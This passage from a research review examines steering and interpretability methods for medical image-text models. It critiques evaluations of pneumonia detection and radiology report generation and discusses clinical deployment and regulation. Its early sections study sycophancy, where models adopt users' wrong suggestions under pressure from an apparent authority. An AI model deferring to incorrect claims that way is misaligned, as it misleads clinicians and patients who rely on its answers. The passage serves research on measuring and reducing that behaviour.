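VIPER did best overall, but it beat the prompt asking the model to act as an expert by only about five points, and did slightly worse than that prompt on the medical models. The attention figures don't explain these results. All four prompts reduced attention to the pressure by similar amounts, and the expert prompt reduced it least but had the second-highest resistance. Attention may contribute to deference, but these measurements don't show that it causes it. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shift away from the visual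 input in general video models and describes the evidence as correlational.

Yuan and colleagues also tried three prompts. All of them reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on neutral questions, and giving the model several worked examples helped most.

The cause may also differ between models. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) gave two medical models the same misleading text but changed its supposed source. MedGemma's answers depended on whether the text was attributed to a senior radiologist or a medical student, although results varied by only 4.4 percentage points across all the sources tested. LLaVA-Med treated the radiologist and the student alike, but it adopted the misleading answer 34.3% of the time when the text had the neutral label "Evidence" and only 16.0% when it was labelled as the model's own earlier finding.

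LLaVA-Med therefore seems to follow text in the prompt regardless of the speaker's authority. This fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation that medical models do poorly because many of them don't follow the task instructions properly. A steering vector for deference to authority might have some effect on MedGemma, but LLaVA-Med would have little such deference for it to change.

### Activation edits against deference

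Text-only models provide the best evidence that steering could help. Panickssery and colleagues had mixed results with their sycophancy vector, but later methods have done better. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 combinations of model and prompt, including a drop from 76.5% to 24.3% for a Llama model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares edits to different parts of small Gemma and Llama models and locates the sycophancy signal in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

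The nearest medical example is *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), in which the model answers questions about electronic health records and receives no images. It uses separate directions for sycophancy and hallucination, and applies each only when a detector finds the corresponding behaviour. This should disturb correct answers less than applying them constantly.

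Fel and colleagues also applied their training penalty to sycophancy in text-only OLMo models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Preference training had made these models more sycophantic, although a language model classified fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples barely helped. Penalising reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved most of what the models gained from that training.

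A first test on a medical image-text model would be fairly easy, because MedGemma's weights are public and the benchmarks already supply questions with and without pressure. The test should also include users who are right, since otherwise an edit that makes the model ignore all corrections would get a perfect score. Accepting right answers should be measured separately from resisting wrong ones. In *EchoBench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 repeated wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, but when users supplied the right answer after a mistake, Gemini adopted it 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 17% of the time.

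## Testing whether a gain is real

A bad edit can score well on a test of diagnosis, just as it can on a test of deference. If most of the patients are ill, a steering vector that only makes the model answer "yes" more often can raise the model's score. Farina and colleagues designed their June 2026 study of pneumonia to catch such false gains. After their checks, only one of three models still showed a clear benefit from steering, and even that result is doubtful.

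### How the pneumonia study worked

The researchers steered three small open models: Google's MedGemma (4 billion parameters), Nvidia's NV-Reason (3 billion) and Stanford's CheXOne (3 billion). The test set had 624 chest X-rays of children, 390 with pneumonia and 234 without. For each X-ray, the researchers asked the model "Does this patient have pneumonia?" and told it to answer only Yes or No.

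The researchers calculated a score from the probabilities the models gave to Yes and No as the next token, rather than reading the models' written answers. A score above 0.5 means that Yes is more probable than No.

They built three mean-difference vectors for each model:

- The text vector contrasts 30 statements that pneumonia is present with 30 that it is absent.
- The image vector contrasts 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 normal ones, all with the same question.
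- The answer vector contrasts 30 affirmative prompts with 30 negative ones. It is meant to encode only "yes" against "no".

For each vector, the researchers tried five layers and nine strengths on 100 development images and kept the combination with the highest F1. They chose thresholds on another 100 development images and used no test images for either choice.

### A gain that was only a change of threshold

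The table gives MedGemma's F1 on the test images, first with the threshold fixed at 0.5 and then with a threshold chosen separately for each condition.

| Vector | F1 at 0.5 | F1 with its own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.891 |
| Text | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Image | 0.859 | 0.899 |
| Answer | 0.873 | 0.887 |

Steering greatly improved the results in the first column, but the answer vector, which was built without any contrast between sick and healthy lungs, did at least as well as the two pneumonia vectors. This is because unsteered MedGemma already separated sick children from healthy ones well, as the second column shows, but scored many of the sick ones below 0.5. Lowering the threshold fixed this without steering.

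Suppose two sick children score 0.45 and 0.40, and two healthy ones score 0.20 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the model misses both sick children. Adding a steering vector that raises every score by 0.2 changes them to 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, which makes all four answers correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.3, without the vector, would also make all four correct.

Let m be the model's raw score (logit) for Yes minus its raw score for No, so that the model answers Yes when m > 0. If steering adds the same amount c to m for every image, the model answers Yes when m + c > 0, or equivalently when m > −c. Steering can improve diagnosis only if it changes m by different amounts for sick and healthy patients.

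Farina and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing a new threshold. The word more often means adjusting scores so that, for example, 80% of the patients who score 0.8 are ill. The team tried each score observed on the threshold images as the threshold and kept the one with the highest F1. The unsteered model should also get its own threshold, since otherwise the steered model has an advantage unrelated to steering.

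However, their procedure may have been slightly unfair to steering. They chose layers and strengths before thresholds, so they presumably compared these settings at a threshold of 0.5. That would favour settings that push scores across 0.5 over settings that rank sick and healthy patients more accurately. Choosing by a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as the area under the ROC curve, would have avoided this.

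### What the control vectors can rule out

The answer vector is a control with no medical meaning. It tests whether a gain could come from the way the model answers. A random vector tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. The researchers used 20 random vectors for each model and steering vector, at the same layer and strength.

Random vectors often changed F1 at the 0.5 threshold substantially. All three of CheXOne's steering vectors scored within or near the random range, as did MedGemma's image and answer vectors. MedGemma's text vector clearly beat the random ones, but the steered model did slightly worse than the unsteered model when each had its own threshold. So a vector can have an effect that random vectors don't reproduce and still not improve diagnosis.

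This control has two weaknesses. With 20 random vectors, a vector that is no better than random still has a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all. The comparison also used only the layer and strength that worked best for the steering vector out of 45 combinations. A fairer control would search those combinations separately for each random vector.

The researchers also tried subtracting the steering vector instead of adding it, but they don't report the results. If adding a pneumonia vector makes Yes more likely, subtracting it should make Yes less likely. A vector that has the same effect in both directions is probably just disturbing the model. An answer vector would also pass this test, so the test can't replace the meaning-free control.

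The remaining source of error is luck in choosing the thresholds, since 100 images is a small sample. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the test images and keeps the thresholds fixed. The nested bootstrap in this study also resamples the 100 threshold images and chooses the thresholds again each time. For the gain from MedGemma's image vector, the nested interval runs from −0.026 to 0.039, so the apparent improvement from 0.891 to 0.899 could easily be chance. The researchers didn't rebuild the vectors or repeat the search for layers and strengths, so even the nested intervals are probably too narrow.

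### The one positive case

NV-Reason is the exception. With separate thresholds, its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the text vector and to 0.873 with the image vector, and the nested intervals for both gains excluded zero.

But 0.769 is what a model would score by answering Yes to every image. Its recall would be 1, because it would catch all 390 sick children, and its precision would be 390/624 = 0.625. This gives

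F1 = 2 × 0.625 × 1 / (0.625 + 1) = 0.769

The match holds to four decimal places. A few other combinations of right and wrong answers give the same figure, but Yes for everyone is the result to expect if the model's scores carry no information. In that case, answering Yes for a share q of the patients gives an F1 of 2pq/(p + q), where p is the share who are ill. This rises with q, so a search for the highest F1 ends at Yes for everyone. The baseline therefore suggests that the unsteered scores were useless at the chosen threshold, and almost any improvement would beat it.

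The next table converts the published sensitivity and specificity into numbers of children. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) and the average probability that the next token is either Yes or No. PR-AUC summarises how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds, and random scores would have a PR-AUC of about 0.625 here.

| NV-Reason | F1 | Healthy children called ill (of 234) | Sick children missed (of 390) | PR-AUC | Probability of Yes or No |
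|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.769 | 234, if always Yes | 0, if always Yes | Not given | Very low |
| Answer vector | 0.798 | 195 | 2 | 0.886 | 0.0002 |
| Text vector | 0.862 | 92 | 25 | 0.916 | 0.053 |
| Image vector | 0.873 | 97 | 13 | 0.864 | 0.246 |

The answer vector had a higher PR-AUC than the image vector, although it was meant to carry no information about pneumonia. Its F1 was low because its threshold was too lenient, not because the model ranked patients badly. The nested interval for its gain over no steering was also above zero, from 0.018 to 0.091. Farina and colleagues set this result aside because the vector was a control, but a gain from a control is a reason to doubt that the other gains are specific to pneumonia.

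The researchers did not report the unsteered model's PR-AUC. If it is close to 0.9, NV-Reason could already rank the children well, and a bad threshold lowered its F1. If it is close to 0.625, steering made the scores informative. This should be easy to check, because the researchers stored the measure and published their code. They also tested random vectors only at the fixed threshold, so we don't know whether a random vector with its own threshold would also have lifted NV-Reason above 0.769.

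The last column suggests another explanation. Unsteered NV-Reason gave almost no probability to either Yes or No, so the score compared two tokens that the model was very unlikely to produce. This may be because its developers trained it to reason in writing, in which case its output would not normally begin with an answer. CheXOne gave nearly all its probability to the two words. The image vector raised NV-Reason's total from almost zero to 0.246, which still leaves three quarters of the probability on other tokens.

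Steering may therefore have helped mainly by moving NV-Reason closer to answering the question. The researchers accept that changing the prompt, adding a few worked examples or restricting the output to the two permitted words might have done the same. The most natural comparison would be to let the model finish its reasoning and then read its answer.

Even if the gain is real, it has little practical value here. Unsteered MedGemma had an F1 of 0.891, higher than NV-Reason with any vector. The F1 scores are also higher than they would be in most clinics, because 62.5% of the children in the test had pneumonia. Among 1,000 children of whom 50 had pneumonia, NV-Reason with the image vector would catch about 48 cases but would also wrongly flag about 394 healthy children, so only about one in nine of its positive answers would be right.

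### The equivalent problem in written reports

A report generator can mention findings more or less readily, although it has no threshold. Steering RadVLM on MIMIC-CXR recovered missing findings and added false ones, much as lowering a classifier's threshold would. To show that steering made the model more accurate, researchers would have to compare it with an unsteered model that mentions findings just as readily. For instance, they could prompt the unsteered model for more thorough reports until it produced as many false findings as the steered one, then compare how many findings each missed. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues count errors at only one steering strength, so their results don't allow this comparison.

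For invented comparisons, report length is the main thing to match, because a shorter report has less room for them. In a regression on 2.8 million scores, Li and colleagues found that longer reports were less likely to count as free of history, even after adjusting for the share of cue words. A suitable meaning-free control would be a vector built from long and short reports that contain no comparisons. If this control lowered the FilBERT score as much as the original vector did, the original vector's comparison content would be irrelevant.

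Li and colleagues took the main directions of variation in reports without comparisons, treated these as writing style, and removed them from their simpler steering vector. The vector then suppressed comparisons less well. They infer that comparison language and style are entangled inside the model. The result could also mean that part of the original effect came from changing the style of the reports.

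### Averages can hide cases that get worse

A steering vector that works well on average may still push many individual cases the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 behaviours in two text-only models, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer. A positive slope means steering worked on that question.

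The slopes varied widely for every behaviour. For several behaviours, nearly half the questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering made the target answer less likely on those questions. An average can hide this. If 60 cases have a slope of 2 and 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, which looks like moderate success.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Vectors generally worked better when the target answer was Yes than when it was No. Many also worked better for one of the answers A and B than for the other, depending on the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced these formats in the examples they used to build the vectors, so balancing doesn't solve the problem. Similar effects are likely when steering answers to a yes-or-no question about an X-ray, so it helps to test the opposite question too ("Are the lungs free of pneumonia?"), which reverses the correct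 answers.

The two models tended to find the same behaviours easy or hard to steer, which suggests that difficulty depends mostly on the behaviour. This fits Braun's later finding that agreement among the training pairs predicts success. When Tan and colleagues changed the prompt, the vectors usually still worked, but less well, especially if the unsteered model behaved very differently under the new prompt. In a hospital, a vector may therefore work worst on the reports that differ most from those used to build it.

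The remedy is to publish how many cases improved, stayed the same and got worse. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues must have these numbers for GREEN, because their significance test pairs each report's steered and unsteered scores, but they publish only averages and a few examples.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering may beat an unsteered model and still be worse than asking the model to behave differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these two methods. It compares how well they make two text-only Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept into their answers to ordinary requests. It uses 500 concepts for each of four model layers.

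A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the requests for each concept and tested it on the other half.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | Average |
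|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting did best, and its lead was much larger on the larger model. The two methods researchers have mainly used on medical models came last in this table. ReFT-r1 also steers along a single direction, but it learns that direction from examples of the desired output. It did more than twice as well as the mean-difference vector, which suggests that the poor results come partly from how researchers find directions and not only from steering itself.

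Stronger steering made every method worse at following the request. Choosing dictionary features with labelled examples didn't help either. It raised the features' area under the ROC curve for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This is more evidence that when a feature fires is a poor predictor of its effect on the model's output.

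Wu and colleagues named features automatically and acknowledge that the names were often shallow. *Steering LLMs?*, the reply in which steering matched fine-tuning, instead took its labels from the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering still performed worse than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. The reply describes feature steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research.

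These results may exaggerate the advantage of prompting in radiology. It is easy to ask a model to mention baseball, but telling it not to miss findings doesn't tell it which findings it is missing. Some medical models also follow instructions badly. For invented comparisons, though, there is an obvious instruction to try: "this is the patient's first scan, so do not compare it with earlier ones." Wang and Li also showed that prompts can matter a great deal for chest X-rays, because they greatly reduced errors by asking narrower questions.

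A study that compares steering with fine-tuning should give both methods the same labelled cases. This needn't take much computing. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) adapts RadVLM's reinforcement learning to LLaVA-Rad, MedGemma and NV-Reason, all of which researchers have also steered. To save computing, it generates four reports per case only once, before training. It uses at most 9,000 training cases and gives a competing training method the same number. A steering study could add a baseline of this size.

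### A checklist

The order below puts cheap checks before expensive ones, so that researchers can drop an edit before asking radiologists to spend time on it.

1. **Hold out data.** Use different patients to build the direction, to choose the layer and strength, and to run the final test. List every setting tried.
2. **Recalibrate.** Choose a separate threshold for the unsteered model and for each steered version. For reports, compare models at the same number of false findings or the same length.
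3. **Use random and meaning-free controls.** Match the size of the edit and give each control the same search for settings. With 99 random directions instead of 20, the chance that a useless vector beats them all falls to 1 in 100.
4. **Count errors by type.** Give false and missing findings separately, and count the cases that got worse.
5. **Try a good prompt.** Spend as much effort on improving the prompt as on tuning the edit, using the same development cases.
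6. **Fine-tune on the same cases.** Score the fine-tuned model on the same test set, with the same software.
7. **Test at another hospital.** Keep the direction, strength and threshold fixed.
8. **Have radiologists read the outputs.** They should see the image but not know which reports come from the steered model. At least two should read each report, because radiologists often disagree.

The table shows how far the pneumonia study and the two main studies of report errors meet these standards.

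| Check | Pneumonia answers | Invented comparisons in BiomedGPT and others | Report errors in RadVLM and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Yes | No separate tuning set described | Yes |
| Recalibration | Yes | No | No |
| Random directions | Yes, at the fixed threshold | Yes | No |
| Meaning-free direction | Yes | No, though one test removed style | No |
| Errors by type | Yes | Partly | Yes, for RadVLM |
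| Prompt baseline | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuned baseline | No | No | Computing cost only |
| Another hospital | No | Yes, with a new strength | Yes, for RadVLM |
| Radiologist reading | No | No | No |

Some entries need qualifying. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say they searched over 20, 50 and 100 features per ranking, but they chose 10 for LLaVA-Rad, so they seem to have searched more widely than they describe. Li and colleagues say they report 95% intervals and correct for multiple tests, but their main results table has no intervals.

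The MAIRA-2 study is not in the table because Bouzid and colleagues measured how much steering changed a report, not whether the report became more accurate.

The prompt baseline is the quickest of the missing checks, since running a new prompt on the whole test set would take no longer than testing one random feature list. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues plan to compare their method with other edits made while the model runs, such as DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, but they don't mention prompting.

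## Tracing an edit and using it in a clinic

In one IU-Xray case, steering made RadVLM report a mild compression deformity of a vertebra, although the radiologist had described only a slightly large heart. To trace such a finding in a hospital, an investigator would need a record of which features the software edited and how strongly, evidence of what those features do, and an explanation of why the sentence appeared. The record is easy to keep, but the published evidence about individual features is thin, and nobody seems to have published a full explanation of even one steered sentence.

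### What a complete record contains

At each token and layer, the edit to RadVLM is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a known number, and the software can save those numbers as it runs. The log is small. The dictionary allows at most 64 active features per token, so a 100-token report edited at four layers produces at most 25,600 entries. If the hospital also keeps the X-ray, the prompt, the exact model, the dictionary, the feature lists, the steering strength and the rule for picking tokens, it can later regenerate the report and generate the one RadVLM would have written without steering.

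Nooralahzadeh and colleagues have released their feature lists and an online dashboard, so outsiders can see which features the edit may change. But their paper shows steered reports without the edits that produced them, and its activity figures can't replace a log of those edits. The researchers measured each feature's activity before the Top-K rule set all but the strongest 64 features to zero, because measuring at that point makes weaker features easier to interpret. A feature can therefore count as active at a token where the rule set it to zero and the edit had nothing to change.

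### What individual RadVLM features fire on

The researchers identify features by their effect on errors in the causal screen, and say they don't label them with clinical concepts. To give readers some idea of what the features respond to, they took 12 features from layer 16 and searched 10,000 unsteered reports for the three passages where each feature was strongest. They summarised each set of passages in a few words, and describe these summaries as an aid to interpretation, not as data.

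The table gives eight of the 12. The last three columns count activations above 2.

| Feature | Role in the screen | Suggested pattern | Studies (of 9,951) | Tokens | Share in second half of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15810 | Boost | Brake on repetition | 43 | 932 | 87% |
| 5872 | Boost | Anatomical checklist | 9,951 | 43,626 | 65% |
| 1925 | Boost | Incidental findings | 9,951 | 167,720 | 44% |
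| 7046 | Boost | Precise left or right | 502 | 917 | 69% |
| 31611 | Suppress | Tubes, lines and leads | 2,853 | 34,058 | 65% |
| 2541 | Suppress | Paired findings | 6,798 | 20,972 | 66% |
| 4240 | Suppress | Closing list of negatives | 825 | 2,203 | 98% |
| 8368 | Suppress | Late repetition, devices | 7,294 | 89,383 | 87% |

Some of these patterns cover only a small part of what the feature does. Feature 1925 got its description from passages about old rib fractures and a nerve stimulator. Few patients have either, yet the feature is active on about 17 tokens of every report. Its value is around 10 in the printed passages but averages 3.2 across all the tokens where it is active, so the description fits its peaks but probably not its usual behaviour. The passages for feature 7046 describe air under the skin on the right side of the chest, so "subcutaneous emphysema" would suit them at least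 as well as "precise laterality".

Feature 5872 responds most strongly to "The lungs are clear. The cardiomediastinal silhouette is within normal". The researchers describe the feature in one place as a careful reporting habit and in another as a generic template for normal reports, and the passages fit both readings. The difference matters because the screen marks the feature for boosting. A habit of checking each part of the chest would help a patient with a lung nodule, while a stronger tendency to write "the lungs are clear" could harm that patient.

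Feature 15810 fires when RadVLM gets stuck in a loop, for example writing "There is a prosthetic aortic valve" again and again. The researchers think the feature stops such loops from getting worse. Feature 8368 fires on the same loop in the same study, and they think it contributes to severity errors there. But a feature that is active during a loop could be causing it, counteracting it or responding to it. The screen can't show which is true of feature 15810, because the feature probably wasn't active in any of the 100 studies.

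The paper also contradicts itself about some features. It says that removing feature 4240 produces more location errors, but it reports an effect of −0.09, which by its own definition means fewer. It describes feature 16965 as active in nearly all studies, but its table lists 290. An auditor should therefore work from the released lists and measurements, not the written descriptions. Automatically generated names can't readily replace those descriptions, because only 1.8% of MAIRA-2's features got names that predicted well when the features fire.

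### From a feature to a sentence

The log would show which edited features were active while RadVLM wrote about the vertebra, but many of them would have been active whatever it wrote. To find out which ones affected what it wrote, an investigator could regenerate the report repeatedly, leaving a different feature out of the edit each time. RadVLM's lists take 20 features for each of four error types and hold at most 160 features per layer, or 640 in total. At the speed of the original screen, generating 640 reports would take about four minutes of processor time.

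If the mention of the vertebra disappears when one boosted feature returns to its normal value, that feature helped produce the sentence. If no single feature makes a difference, several edits probably combined to produce it. Measuring how the probability of the sentence changes would be better still, because a tiny change can be enough to switch the wording.

Even a clear result would explain only what steering added, not whether the image encoder had detected anything odd about the spine. To test this, the investigator could keep the edit and swap in other patients' X-rays. If the model kept describing the deformity, the sentence would have little to do with the original patient's image.

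Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that every edit maps to a named feature, a measurable effect and a position in the report. This is true of the edit if "named" means identified by a number. But the effects they measure are averages over 100 reports, and an average effect on missing findings doesn't explain why a particular report includes an invented vertebra.

### SAE-Rad and features from the image

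An earlier system made a more direct attempt to connect reports with images. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, presented SAE-Rad, which writes reports from named image features instead of editing a report generator. It works as follows:

1. The image encoder RAD-DINO turns a chest X-ray into a single vector.
2. A dictionary of 49,152 features rewrites the vector. About 14 features are active on an average image, and together they explain 84% of the variation.
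3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has already described each feature in words, after reading the radiologists' reports for the ten X-rays that activate it most.
4. For a new X-ray, Claude receives the descriptions of the active features, with scores for their importance, and writes the findings section.

The table compares its accuracy on MIMIC-CXR with that of other systems from the time. RadFact uses a language model to check whether each sentence in one report has support in the other, in both directions.

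| System | Macro-F1, 14 observations | RadFact F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the most similar training X-ray | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| CheXagent | 22.5 | 36.9 |
| SAE-Rad | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| MAIRA-1 | 38.6 | 47.8 |
| MAIRA-2 | 41.6 | 50.4 |

SAE-Rad was clearly better than CheXagent on the 14 observations but barely ahead on RadFact, and MAIRA-2 beat it on both. SAE-Rad's estimated training cost was $3.25, compared with $4,000 for MAIRA-2.

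Some sentences in an SAE-Rad report come from text rather than image features, because Claude also receives the reason for the exam and up to three of the patient's past reports. One printed report mentions a history of melanoma, which a chest X-ray could not show. In a test on 60 X-rays with an earlier prompt, a good part of what SAE-Rad got right came from this text. Adding the reasons for the exam and the past reports raised RadFact recall from 28% to 40%, while precision fell slightly.

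The instructions also tell Claude that some features may be inaccurate and to resolve conflicts by importance or majority, so it can drop or reinterpret a feature without any record of the change. Abdulaal and colleagues point out that software could instead join the feature descriptions, which would give each sentence a known source but leave contradictions in the report. They don't report the accuracy of this version.

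To show where a feature acts, the researchers trained a diffusion model to generate a chest X-ray from RAD-DINO's vector. They turned a feature up or down, regenerated the X-ray and highlighted what had changed. Turning up the pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to the image, and turning it down removed one. A feature for an enlarged heart behaved similarly.

This is a useful check on a feature's name, and there is no comparable check for RadVLM's features. But the researchers show only these two features, which they picked after looking at the images that activate them. The method shows what the image generator draws when the vector changes, which may differ from what the encoder relied on in the original image. Suppose a feature responds to the wires that heart surgery leaves behind. If most patients with those wires also have a large heart, the generator may draw a larger heart along with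 the wires. The generated images are 128 by 128 pixels, which is too coarse to show a small nodule.

Later work has extended SAE-Rad's ideas more than it has tested them with doctors. The dictionary study of MAIRA-2 examined the language decoder instead of the image encoder, and *CXR-LanIC* (2025) presents an interpretable classifier for chest X-rays. Wesp and colleagues studied CT and MRI, and showed that features can also retrieve similar images, which an auditor could inspect alongside the patient's own. With BiomedParse, images retrieved using only five features per image had an average similarity of 0.95 to the original, compared with 0.98 for the full vector. A single feature reached 0.93, so this measure may be too lenient to show that the cases are clinically alike. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

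### Running a steered model

A hospital should give the model, dictionary, feature lists, layers and strength a single version number, because changing any of them can change what the others do. For example, a feature's direction applies to the activations of the model its dictionary was trained on. After an update to that model's weights, a different direction may represent the concept. The edit would still run without an error, but it might change something else. The version should also cover image preprocessing and the prompt, since both affect the activations.

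After a model update, the safe course is to train new dictionaries, repeat the screen and validate the result again. For RadVLM, everything before validation takes about 27 processor hours. Testing the old lists first could save time if the update was small, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues didn't try this. Validation should follow the checklist for a new edit and include the updated model without steering, because the update may have fixed the errors the edit was meant to correct.

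The strength should depend on how many extra false findings the hospital will tolerate. RadVLM's unsteered reports on MIMIC-CXR averaged 1.60 false findings, and steering at a strength of 0.2 raised this to 1.94. Suppose a hospital accepts a rise of 5%, to 1.68. If false findings grew in proportion to the strength, the hospital could use a strength of only about 0.05, half the lowest value tested. The edit would then recover about 160 missing findings instead of 654. The relationship may not be linear, so the hospital would have to count both false and missing findings at several strengths.

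This takes more cases than the 200 the researchers used for tuning. If a fifth of the variance in error counts is luck, as in the earlier rough calculation for the screen, the average over 200 reports could be off by about 0.08 in either direction, which is the whole allowance in this example. With 1,000 reports, the margin would shrink to about 0.035. The hospital should choose the highest strength whose margin stays below the limit, then confirm it on new cases.

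An edit that suppresses comparisons needs a switch that turns it off only when the model receives an earlier scan. If an earlier scan exists in the archive but the software didn't pass it to the model, the model is still inventing a comparison when it writes "unchanged". The case is harder when the model receives past reports without their images, because it can compare the current scan only with someone else's description. The hospital should validate the model with the edit on and with it off. RadVLM's published lists don't help here because the researchers didn't screen for comparison errors.

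Once the system is running, the hospital can monitor how long the reports are, how often they mention each finding, and how large the edits are relative to the activations, all without knowing the right answer for each patient. A sudden change might come from a new scanner, a software fault or a different mix of patients. Feature 15810 could flag repetition, but a few lines of code would find repeated sentences without a dictionary.

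Accuracy is harder to monitor. Radiologists' corrections are a natural source of data, but a radiologist who starts from a draft may overlook what the draft omits. A second radiologist could read a small random sample of cases without seeing the drafts. The hospital could also generate unsteered reports for some patients in the background to check whether steering still helps. If it doesn't, setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model exactly, which is an advantage over retraining.

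### Changing the strength under FDA and EU rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer agree some changes to an AI device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and their impact. FDA reviews the plan with the device's application. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes, even significant ones, without a new application each time.

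Changes to steering strength look well suited to such a plan, because the strength is a single number and the manufacturer can test a range of values beforehand. For instance, the plan could allow strengths from 0 to 0.2 as long as false findings stay below a stated limit on a fixed set of cases. New feature lists would be harder to include, because the manufacturer could specify how it would choose and test the features but not which ones it would edit. Without a plan, a change of strength could require a new application if it significantly affected the device. A hospital shouldn't assume that it may change the strength itself unless the plan allows local adjustment.

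The rules for devices that generate text may soon become more specific. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices, covering risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper isn't guidance, and Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that some of its monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* summarises one proposal, loosely modelled on physician training, under which a device would pass benchmark tests and then a clinical check.

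Manufacturers might also have to monitor the general model on which their device is built. This would matter a great deal for steering because a change to that model could make the dictionary useless. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, so the outcome is hard to predict. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

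The EU's AI Act has a similar principle for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but only changes that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment can count as substantial. A documented range of steering strengths should therefore cause fewer problems than an unplanned change. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so its rules on medical devices matter more for now.

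### No reader study of a steered model

No radiologist reader study or prospective trial of a steered medical image-text model appears to have been published. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say their method isn't validated for clinical decisions and that no report generator, steered or not, should replace a radiologist's review.

The closest evidence comes from a small reader study of SAE-Rad, which isn't a steered model. One radiologist, in the third year of specialist training, checked 30 reports on ten X-rays without knowing their source. The radiologist changed or deleted at least three quarters of the sentences from each source: 45 of 59 from SAE-Rad, 52 of 62 from CheXagent and 35 of 44 from the most similar training reports. Clinically significant errors affected three of SAE-Rad's sentences, eight of CheXagent's and five from the training reports. Abdulaal and colleagues emphasise that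 SAE-Rad had the fewest, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

A reader study could change the verdict on steering RadVLM, because patients are affected by the report the radiologist has corrected, not the draft. On MIMIC-CXR, steering reduced the number of missing findings by 654 but added 1,352 errors of false finding, location or severity. If radiologists noticed half of the missing findings in a draft and corrected 80% of the other errors, steering would prevent 327 errors in the final reports and add 270, a small improvement. If they corrected only 60% of the other errors, it would add 541 and do more harm than good. The most informative study would give radiologists steered drafts, unsteered drafts and no draft on comparable cases, and measure the time they take and the errors left in the reports they sign.
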